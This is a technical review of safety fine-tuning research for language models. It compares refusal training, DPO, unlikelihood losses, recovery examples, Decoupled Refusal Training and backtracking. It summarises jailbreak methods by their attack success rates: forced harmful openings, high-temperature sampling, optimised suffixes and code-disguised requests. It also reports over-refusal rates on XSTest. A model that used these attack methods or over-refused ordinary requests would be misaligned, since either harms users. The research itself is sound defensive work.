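If an answer has probability p, the number of independent draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. A full set of 392 answers, all drawn at temperature 1, would include it only 32% of the time. If the answer's probability were 1%, the same number of draws would include it 98% of the time.

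Raising the temperature reduces the number of draws needed to find a compliant opening. In a two-token model where that opening has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, its probability rises to 1.0% at temperature 1.5 and 3.1% at temperature 2. A 95% chance of drawing it at least once then requires 301 draws at temperature 1.5 and 97 at temperature 2.

But the higher temperature also applies to the rest of the answer. Suppose each of the next 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance at temperature 1 of being a stray token that ruins the text, and that this chance grows with temperature in the same way as the chance of a compliant opening. An answer is usable only if it opens compliantly and then stays coherent.

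| Temperature | Compliant opening | Next 100 tokens coherent | Draws for a 95% chance of a usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 99.5% | about 58,100 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 90.5% | 3,310 |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 36.9% | 817 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 2,200 |

Under these assumptions, a moderate increase in temperature works better than a large one. A sampler could also use temperature 2 for only the first token and then return to 1, which would reduce the number of draws to 107. The answer would read like ordinary output from the second token on.

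How fast coherence collapses depends on the model. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together gain probability faster than the single stray token assumed here. But the recent open-weight models that Howard and colleagues tested still mostly wrote coherent refusals at temperature 2.0. Refusals probably stay coherent more easily than detailed harmful answers because they follow a stock pattern.

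Classifiers can also mislabel incoherent text. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the classifier that Huang and colleagues used sometimes labelled answers harmful when they contained only markers for unknown words or the end of the text, so Huang and colleagues filtered those answers out. A classifier that checks only for harm will make the opposite mistake and pass nonsense as safe, and the model will then learn to answer harmful requests with nonsense. Sorting therefore needs at least a third category for answers that are neither coherent refusals nor harmful.

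Even an accurate classifier can leave the set of answers it labels harmful unreliable. If 3% of the answers are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones, only 0.3% of the answers labeled safe are harmful, but just 36% of those labeled harmful actually are. This matters little for training on refusals, but a good deal for any loss that uses the harmful samples.

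### What do the safe samples teach?

Finding rare harmful answers does not by itself make fine-tuning on the safe ones more effective. In the two-token model, every answer kept for fine-tuning is a refusal, whatever the sampling temperature. If the refusal token already has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to its logit has a magnitude of only 0.001, whether the developer sampled at temperature 1 or 2. The harmful samples found at the higher temperature have no effect on training unless a separate loss lowers their probability, though developers can use them to identify which requests need more attention.

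Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, derived a result that makes the same limit visible for whole answers. Let α be the share of a model's answers that a safety filter accepts. Among all distributions that contain only accepted answers, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the model's own distribution with the rejected answers removed, at a distance of

−log α

For a model that is safe 99.9% of the time on some request, almost every draw is accepted, but this distance is only 0.001, so the filtered samples look much like what the model would have written anyway. If the model is safe only 5% of the time (α = 5%), the distance is 3.0 and there is plenty to learn, but the developer needs an average of 20 draws for each accepted refusal.

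Sampling at a higher temperature does add refusals that begin in unusual ways to the safe answers. The most useful are those that start to comply and then refuse. In the earlier worked sequence, the model complied at the first token 0.67% of the time and then refused in 10% of those cases, or about one answer in 1,500. At temperature 2, both choices are closer to even, and the rate rises to one in 53. These answers are recovery examples in the model's own words, and they provide training signal at positions that ordinary refusals never reach.

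Training on the unusual refusals degrades the model's writing. Fine-tuning on text sampled at temperature 2 teaches a model to write at temperature 1 roughly as it used to write at temperature 2, including the stray words. Filtering for coherence reduces the problem but can't remove it, because odd but readable phrasing will pass.

### The model's own refusals or another model's?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare safety data from the model itself with data from another source, and in most of them the model's own data worked better. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one condition, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. This gave the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench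 for every model family. Pairing preferred answers from GPT-4o or a larger open model with the model's own rejected answers was among the worst options for safety, although general benchmark scores barely differed between conditions.

Their explanation is that a model can distinguish GPT-4o's writing from its own by style alone. With such pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, before the model had learned much about safety. A linear classifier could also separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin. This explanation concerns pairs, so it doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning on refusals alone.

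*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* offers a test that is closer to supervised training. Each model wrote its own refusals to 5,000 harmful requests, and a keyword filter removed any responses that weren't refusals. On Gemma2-2B, this data gave 46.8% lower attack success than refusals written in advance by Llama 3 8B. That figure is probably a relative reduction, since the attack success rate with the model's own data was below 2%. If so, the absolute gain is small. The comparison also changed the answers to harmless requests, so the refusals may not account for the whole difference.

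Lee and colleagues worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. To get enough refusals without a huge number of draws, they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the answers that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, accepted, and trained the model to give them without the added instruction. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, in per cent, were:

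| Training data | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, StrongReject | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| SafeChain (another model's answers) | 47.3 | 57.5 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 (another model's answers) | 37.4 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe (own answers) | 28.7 | 9.6 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

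The comparison with SafeChain is the most informative because both methods used the same prompts. It still mixes two changes, since ThinkSafe had the model generate its own answers and also explicitly instructed it to refuse. STAR-1 did slightly better on StrongReject but over-refused more. A model that answers 29% of HarmBench requests harmfully is still far from safe.

ThinkSafe also had a better average safety score than a version that filtered the model's own samples without the instruction to refuse. Of these experiments, that version is the closest to generation-aware alignment, though it lacks the grid of decoding settings. If the aim is only to collect refusals, instructing the model to refuse seems to work better than drawing more samples.

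Part of the advantage of training on a model's own text may be unrelated to refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuning models on new answers to a set of ordinary questions with fine-tuning them on their own answers. The new answers damaged safety far more than the models' own answers, which improved it slightly after one pass through the data and reduced it slightly after more training. Another model's refusals may therefore do some harm just because they are unfamiliar text.

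### Settings and openings outside the grid

The grid leaves out settings that deployed models use. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists recommended values for several open models. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct runs at temperature 1.1, above the grid's highest, with p = 0.95. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct combines temperature 0.7 with k = 20 and p = 0.8, whereas the grid changes only one of the three at a time. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities and not the sampler, so gains could well extend to such settings, but none of the comparisons above measures this.

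Safety training that ignores decoding settings doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to them. The reasoning models in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* still became more harmful as temperature rose, even after that paper's own safety training. Training on varied samples isn't the only possible remedy, however. Qi and colleagues sharply reduced harm across the 49 settings by training on recovery examples, without using any samples from those settings.

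Forced prefixes are a harder case for this method. When a sampled answer opens harmfully and stays harmful, filtering removes it from the safe set, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model on how to continue after that opening. The model can learn to recover only from the rare answers that start harmfully and then become safe, and these cover only openings it generated itself. An attacker can force a 40-token opening that no decoding setting in the grid would produce in millions of samples.

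## Can a model be trained directly against its own harmful samples?

A developer can train a model to make its own harmful samples less likely, instead of discarding them as fine-tuning on safe samples does. This training also covers the text after a harmful opening, which ordinary refusals don't include. But probabilities sum to 1, so making one harmful answer less likely shifts probability to other answers, some of which may also be harmful.

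### Losses that lower probability

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses supervised training by minimising log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted token. This pushes the token's score down with a strength of 1 − p, which is greatest when the token is already very unlikely.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a gentler loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. They listed unwanted tokens at each position, such as words that had already appeared, and added this term to the usual loss for each of them:

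−log(1 − p)

Unlikelihood training is weak against rare harmful openings and much stronger against the tokens that follow them. It pushes the unwanted token's score down by p, the token's probability, and pushes the score of every other token i up by p · pᵢ / (1 − p), where pᵢ is that token's probability. A harmful opening with a probability of 0.7% therefore gets a push of only 0.007. Lyu and colleagues measured a probability of about 0.5 for tokens in the middle of a harmful answer in base models, so a token there would get a push of about 0.5.

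Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took DPO and dropped the preferred answer. For an unwanted answer y to a request x, their loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y|x) / q(y|x))^β)

where π is the current model and q the model before this training. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

2π^β / (π^β + q^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the weight is 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at a hundredth. As β approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent.

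In DPO itself, the weight on the rejected answer depends on the margin, which is how much more the preferred answer's log-probability has risen since the start of training than the rejected answer's. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, whether the preferred answer became more likely or the rejected one became less likely.

| Loss | Lower bound | Downward push as the unwanted answer becomes rare |
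| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | None | Stays near full strength |
| Unlikelihood | 0 | Fades with the token's probability |
| Negative preference optimization | 0 | Fades relative to the original model |
| DPO, rejected answer | 0 for the whole loss | Fades as the margin grows |

The lower bound matters because most words in a harmful answer are ordinary English. An optimizer can keep reducing an unbounded loss by making those words less likely, long after the answer's probability has become negligible. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget facts about invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent scored best after six update steps and then declined sharply. At 5%, gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general ability to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. At 10%, only their method, combined with ordinary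 training on the facts to be kept, passed the threshold for successful forgetting while largely preserving the model's general ability.

A bounded loss slows the parameters' drift from their starting point but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, this drift grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under their loss. They tested forgetting rather than refusal, though the risk of damaging the model's ordinary language ability should be much the same.

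None of these bounds determines where in an answer the change happens. A 100-token answer becomes a hundred times less likely if every token's probability falls by about 4.5%, or if the first token's probability falls a hundredfold and the rest don't change. DPO and negative preference optimization score whole answers, so both outcomes give the same loss. If the opening of the answer is forced, lowering only the first token's probability provides no protection, and lowering every token's slightly provides very little.

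### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.90 and has two harmful openings, with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, and the developer has sampled only the first harmful one. If training removes that opening and leaves the scores of the other two openings unchanged, the probability of a refusal rises to about 0.957, but the probability of the unsampled harmful opening also rises slightly, to about 0.043.

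In practice, the other scores move too. Any loss that penalizes a single token raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. The table compares the two calculations when training cuts the first harmful option to a tenth of its original probability. It also includes a case where someone has forced the model into a harmful opening and refusal is the least likely option.

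| Situation | Refusal | Suppressed harmful option | Other harmful option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of an answer, before training | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| After, other scores fixed | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| After, all scores free to move | 98.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| After a forced opening, before training | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| After, other scores fixed | 19% | 5% | 76% |
| After, all scores free to move | 6% | 5% | 89% |

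With free scores, suppressing one harmful opening also reduces the other, because the refusal gains nearly all the probability they lose. After the forced opening, the same training makes refusal rarer. For a single token, gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization all follow the same path here and differ only in speed, so a bounded loss doesn't fix the problem.

In a real model, tokens share parameters instead of each having a separately adjustable score, so lowering the score of one harmful word can also lower the scores of related words or raise those of unrelated ones.

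### A growing margin can hide a rising harmful answer

DPO supplies a preferred answer to receive the probability, but its loss depends only on the margin. In October 2024, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what this allows. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected answer. After one small training step the log-probabilities change by about

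Δ log π(y⁺) ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

Δ log π(y⁻) ≈ C · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is positive. Each change contains the product g⁺·g⁻, which is large when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The margin grows by C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which can't be negative, but the individual answers can move in either direction.

If ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 1 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, the preferred answer gains 2.5C and the rejected answer gains 0.5C. The loss improves even though the harmful answer becomes more likely. If the two norms are swapped, both answers become less likely, and the rejected one falls faster.

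On summarisation data, Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected answers usually lost probability together, because the rejected answer often had the larger gradient. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the rejected answer is certain to lose probability when its gradient is larger than the chosen answer's, and proposes enforcing that condition during training. The condition is only a safeguard, since breaking it doesn't always do harm.

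Shared wording seems to cause much of the entanglement. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more likely. When both answers continued with identical words, the correct answer became less likely, and longer shared endings made the drop larger. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were nearly parallel. The formula didn't fully explain the result, because these runs didn't meet its condition for a drop. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the one-step approximation was too loose.

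A refusal shares few words with a detailed harmful answer, so this problem should be milder for such pairs than for pairs of similar answers. The experiments included no safety data, so they did not test this.

### Training for refusal that reduced refusals

When training lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, it matters most if the lost probability goes to something harmful. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most. When "Yes" was preferred over "No", much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as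 lower-case "yes".

Their explanation is based on the vectors that a model uses to represent words. Training moves the model towards the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, which here is the negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every harmful request in the training set, and a judge labelled them. A refusal was preferred over a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on unseen requests. A trade-off between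 safety and usefulness doesn't explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

Training on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training separately on pairs of two non-refusals. DPO on human-labelled "gold" answers from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Self-written pairs can also work, and they gave Wang and colleagues their best safety results. The pairs that failed all had too little contrast between the preferred and rejected answers.

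Razin and colleagues turned this into a filter. They add up the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of an answer, giving H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and compute

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score predicts more displacement. In tests on general preference data, ranking training subsets by CHES matched their ranking by displacement, while the number of word edits between the two answers predicted almost nothing. Shared words alone therefore seem unlikely to explain displacement. The safety experiments used a length-adjusted version of CHES and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

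Other corrections change the loss instead of the data:

- An added supervised term on the preferred answer prevented the drop in refusals, though Razin and colleagues got a larger increase from filtering. DPO-Positive, a related variant, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability.
- Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. To first order, the preferred answer then can't fall and the rejected one can't rise. They also suggest contrasting only the tokens that distinguish the two answers.
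- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the push against the rejected answer depend on the current probabilities of both answers.

*Suan* (2026) still found displacement when training Gemma-2. DPO and a safety-specific variant, SafeDPO, both sharply reduced the probability of preferred answers. The paper counters this with a term that limits drift from the original model. DPO's safety and output quality both broke down at β = 0.01, the setting that least limits this drift. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats displacement as a critical flaw and cites the evidence favoring filtering over adding a supervised term.

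### Penalising the base model's preferences

Bach and colleagues train on harmful answers without targeting the harmful words themselves. At each position in an answer, they select the 100 tokens that the base model favors most strongly. Training adds a penalty on the squares of those tokens' scores, with more weight at positions where the base model favors a larger share of the vocabulary.

A second term preserves the rest of the model's behaviour by training the model to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. This combination exaggerates whatever post-training changed. The penalty uses 330 harmful request–answer pairs and the imitation uses 5,000 mathematics problems. An epoch takes about five minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

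Their forced-opening test on the same four chat models gave these results before and after the training:

| Model | Attack success before | After | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 48% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 83% |

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most slightly more than a point. Of the 321 answers from Qwen-3-8B that counted as safe after training, 196 contained explicit reasoning about safety, compared with 9 before. The human raters scored harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so some of the "safe" answers may have been partly harmful or incoherent.

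These are large gains for so little training, but it isn't clear why the method works. Because the penalty squares the scores of selected tokens, it pulls them towards zero from either side, which raises any negative scores. Zero isn't a meaningful target, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. After training, the most common base-favored tokens appeared even more often in all four models. That would make sense if the penalty pushed their probabilities further below the base model's. But if such tokens are a sign of unfinished safety training, as Bach and colleagues hold, the improved models look less finished than the originals.

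They report no run with only the penalty or only the imitation. The penalty probably accounts for much of the gain, since it is the part that uses harmful text. The exaggerated teacher could also have contributed, since a similar exaggeration worked well at decoding time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 0.8% after training on recovery examples and 0.5% with this method, a difference of one answer across 384 requests.

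### Deliberately elicited answers as rejected examples

Well-trained models rarely produce harmful answers, so developers may lack rejected examples that contrast clearly with safe ones. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) deliberately elicited harmful completions from models to supply these examples. They paired each completion with the model's ordinary refusal of the same request and used a safety classifier to remove pairs in which the refusal wasn't safe or the elicited answer wasn't harmful.

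The training used pairs from a pool of 2,000 requests and SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Averaging matters because refusals are shorter than harmful answers. The average share of harmful answers across four test sets fell from 37.1% to 7.6% for a version of Alpaca and from 35.4% to 16.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. (The four results behind the 37.1% figure average 37.6%.) Scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points.

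The source of the rejected answers made a large difference. With harmful answers from three other sources, Alpaca's harmful share ended between roughly 11% and 31%. On Mistral, one of those sources raised the harmful share to more than 41%, above the untrained model's. That source's answers were often cut off or ungrammatical, so the model may have learned to avoid broken text instead of harmful content. But the same source worked well on Alpaca, so poor quality can't be the whole explanation.

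Chae and colleagues left the Llama and Qwen models out of this part because those models already refused too reliably to show much improvement. The results therefore concern strengthening weak refusals on ordinary requests and don't show what happens after a forced opening.

### Do harmful examples add anything to refusals?

A direct test would train one model on a set of refusals and another on the same refusals paired with harmful answers. Neither Chae and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues report this comparison. Chae and colleagues' results differed by the source of the rejected answers, while the preferred answer was always an ordinary refusal, which suggests that the rejected answers affect the outcome. But the classifier may have kept different requests for each source, and even the better rejected answers might not improve on training with refusals alone.

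*Suan* offers some support for using harmful examples in training. Across several base models, supervised fine-tuning mainly made the models more useful, while preference training markedly improved their resistance to attacks. One preference method, IPO, improved safety only slightly, so including rejected answers in the data evidently isn't enough for a large gain. The methods compared also differ in their whole loss, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the rejected answers in particular.

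Zhang and colleagues compared negative examples with replacement answers more directly, by training some models to say "I don't know" when asked about the invented authors. Their negative loss did better, and the models trained on replacement answers also said "I don't know" to everyday questions they should have answered. But the test measured how closely a model resembled one that had never seen the authors, which penalized stock replies. A stock refusal is a good result in safety training, so the negative loss's advantage may not carry over. The spread to everyday questions is still relevant because it is a form of over-refusal.

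The case for training a model against its own harmful samples is plausible but unproven. The samples are most likely to help when they are coherent and clearly harmful, and when training also keeps the probability of refusal from falling. They could matter most when the model has to continue from a forced opening. But in that setting, lowering the probability of one harmful continuation tends to raise the probability of another, unless the training data include a refusal that continues from the same opening.

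## Can a model learn to refuse after its answer has begun harmfully?

A model can learn to refuse after starting a harmful answer if its training data include answers that switch from harmful content to a refusal. Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. They read oddly because the harmful answer breaks off, often mid-sentence, and an unrelated refusal follows. People and well-trained models don't normally write such text, so developers have to assemble it.

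Recovery examples avoid the main problem with training against harmful samples, which is that it can shift probability from one harmful continuation to another. In the previous section's example, a forced opening left the refusal with a 10% probability and two harmful continuations with 50% and 40%. Supervised training on the refusal raises its score in proportion to 0.9 and lowers the other two scores in proportion to 0.5 and 0.4, so both harmful continuations become less likely.

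### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from older safety-testing data, and made sure none appeared in their test sets. For each request x, they generated a refusal r with Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer h with a copy of the same model whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning.

Whenever a triplet comes up in training, the procedure draws a number k. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the first k tokens of the harmful answer go before the refusal. The loss to minimise is

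α · E( −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ) + (1 − α) · E( −log π(y′ | x′) )

with α = 0.2. The first term raises the probability of the refusal given the request and the harmful opening. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing them. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset and y′ is the answer that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to it before this training. This term anchors the model to its old behaviour on harmless requests.

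The training was short. Each batch held 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and ten passes over the triplets come to 160 update steps. The model saw about 1,280 harmful openings in all. The table gives attack success rates before and after:

| Test condition | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
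| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The varied-decoding test uses the grid of 49 settings described earlier. In the suffix test, an optimiser searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The suffix test was the hardest of the tests after training. Neither kind of attack appeared in the training data.

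The model learned to refuse even after harmful openings unlike those it was trained on. The forced tokens in the test came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas those in training came from a Llama model, and the requests were different too. The training also increased the KL divergence from the base model well beyond the first few tokens of a harmful answer, so it affected later positions that standard safety training barely changes.

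Usefulness fell slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. It doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. A model that starts refusing late in its answer may already have given some help, so this strict threshold overstates the safety of a model trained to recover more than that of a model that refuses at once.

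The table also doesn't show how much of the gain came from ordinary refusals, which made up half the safety examples, because it compares the trained model only with the original. Ordinary refusals can't explain much of the gain after forced openings, since Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training had already included plenty of them. They could explain part of the gain under varied decoding, where it also helps to make compliant openings rarer.

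### A switch at every position

Each recovery example teaches the model to switch from harm to refusal at a single, randomly chosen point. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) introduced Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches the switch at every position in the harmful answer. They had noticed that safety-trained models usually refuse almost immediately or not at all. Across 800 test queries, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. The 70B version refused within the first five tokens 441 times and later only twice.

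Their loss for one triplet is

−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term is a recovery example, with k drawn at random from 0 to the full length of the harmful answer. At every position t in the harmful answer, the second term trains the model to write "sorry" instead of the next harmful token. An answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 examples of switching to a refusal. This takes little extra computation, because a transformer computes its predictions for all positions in one pass. The second term teaches only the first word of the refusal, so the model learns the rest from the first term.

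The loss doesn't train the model to predict the harmful tokens because, as with Qi and colleagues' loss, doing so would teach it to begin harmfully and then apologise. Training still changes these tokens' probabilities, because raising the score of "sorry" lowers the probability of every other token in proportion to its current value. After a harmful opening, the most likely token is usually another harmful one, so its probability usually falls the most.

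Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the refusals, and a maliciously fine-tuned Llama model wrote the harmful answers. For the smaller models, they updated all the weights and dropped 95% of the "sorry" targets. For the larger models, they trained only a small set of added weights and kept every target.

They then put 200 harmful questions to the models in six kinds of attack, though only 50 of the questions in the two most expensive ones. People judged the answers, which the models wrote under greedy decoding. The comparison model had the same instruction data and twice as many ordinary refusals, to match the two answers in each triplet. The "before" rows in this table show that comparison model, except for LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, where they show Meta's released version:

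| Model | Attack success, average | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-MoE, before | 77.1% | 55.0 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-MoE, after | 12.6% | 55.8 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| LLaMA3-70B, before | 70.6% | 78.6 | 70.2 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B, after | 8.8% | 77.6 | 70.4 | 96.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, before | 34.9% | 91.6 | 78.4 | 97.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, after | 2.2% | 89.0 | 77.6 | 94.3 |

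The paper reports that training cut Mistral-MoE's average failure rate from 79.1% to 8.7%, but that average leaves out the attack that disguises a request as a code-completion task, where the trained model still failed 32% of the time. Helpfulness scores held up well for the two base models, while the instruction-tuned model lost 2.3 points on average.

An ablation in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tests the two terms of the loss separately on LLaMA3-70B. The recovery-example term alone gives the same results the paper reports for Qi and colleagues' method, so the ablation also serves as a comparison with plain recovery examples.

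| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples | "Sorry" at every position | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text to complete, without the chat format | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Automated rewording | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Automatically evolved prompts | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Role-play with a supposed cipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
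| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

Recovery examples achieved most of the possible gain on the completion test, which is the closest to a forced opening. They did not help against requests disguised as code or reworded automatically. Training the model to switch to refusal at every position helped against all six attacks, presumably because the model can refuse once its own answer makes the harm obvious. This model made 22.3% of its refusals after the thirtieth token. Attack success rates were nearly the same when any response containing a harmful step counted as a successful attack, so these late refusals usually came before any harmful instructions.

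DPO on the same safe and harmful answers was far less effective than Decoupled Refusal Training. On LLaMA3-8B, the completion attack succeeded 93.0% of the time after ordinary refusal training, 88.5% after DPO, and 6.0% after Decoupled Refusal Training. DPO never trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

The drawback is over-refusal, which the three helpfulness tests don't measure. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, LLaMA3-70B's over-refusal rate was 64.0%, against 18.8% with ordinary refusals. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The drop in over-refusal is worth that increase, but the 200 examples came from XSTest, so the model may refuse other kinds of borderline requests more often.

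Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the defence depends too heavily on one word. They forced the model to begin with an apology followed by a promise to comply anyway, and it stayed safe on every query. Attack success remained stable when they replaced greedy decoding with various sampling settings.

### Discarding the harmful opening

If a model refuses partway through an answer, the user can still read what came before the refusal. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe. The software then removes everything up to that token from the output and shows only the new answer. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model identify what went wrong.

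The training has a supervised stage and a DPO stage. The first minimises

−log π(reset, r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − log π(r | x)

where r is a safe answer. To choose k, the researchers cut the harmful answer at random points until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the opening unsafe. Cutting too early would have taught the model to reset after harmless words.

The DPO stage uses two kinds of pairs:

- To encourage resets, the preferred answer begins harmfully, resets and ends safely, and the rejected answer continues harmfully.
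- To discourage needless resets, the preferred answer is safe throughout, and the rejected one begins in the same way, resets and then turns harmful.

Both answers in a pair share an opening, so its log-probability cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's term from the other's. The loss therefore acts only on what follows the opening, and the first kind of pair doesn't make the harmful opening more likely, even though the preferred answer contains it.

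Supervised training alone rarely made the models reset. On harmful test requests, Gemma-2-2B reset in 2.4% of its answers and Llama-3-8B in 0.2%. Adding DPO raised the rates to 60.6% and 49.9%. The next table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from these models and from versions trained in the same two stages but without resets.

| Test condition | Gemma, no reset | Gemma, reset | Llama, no reset | Llama, reset |
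| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One answer at temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Worst of 10 at temperature 1 | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Forced agreeable opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |

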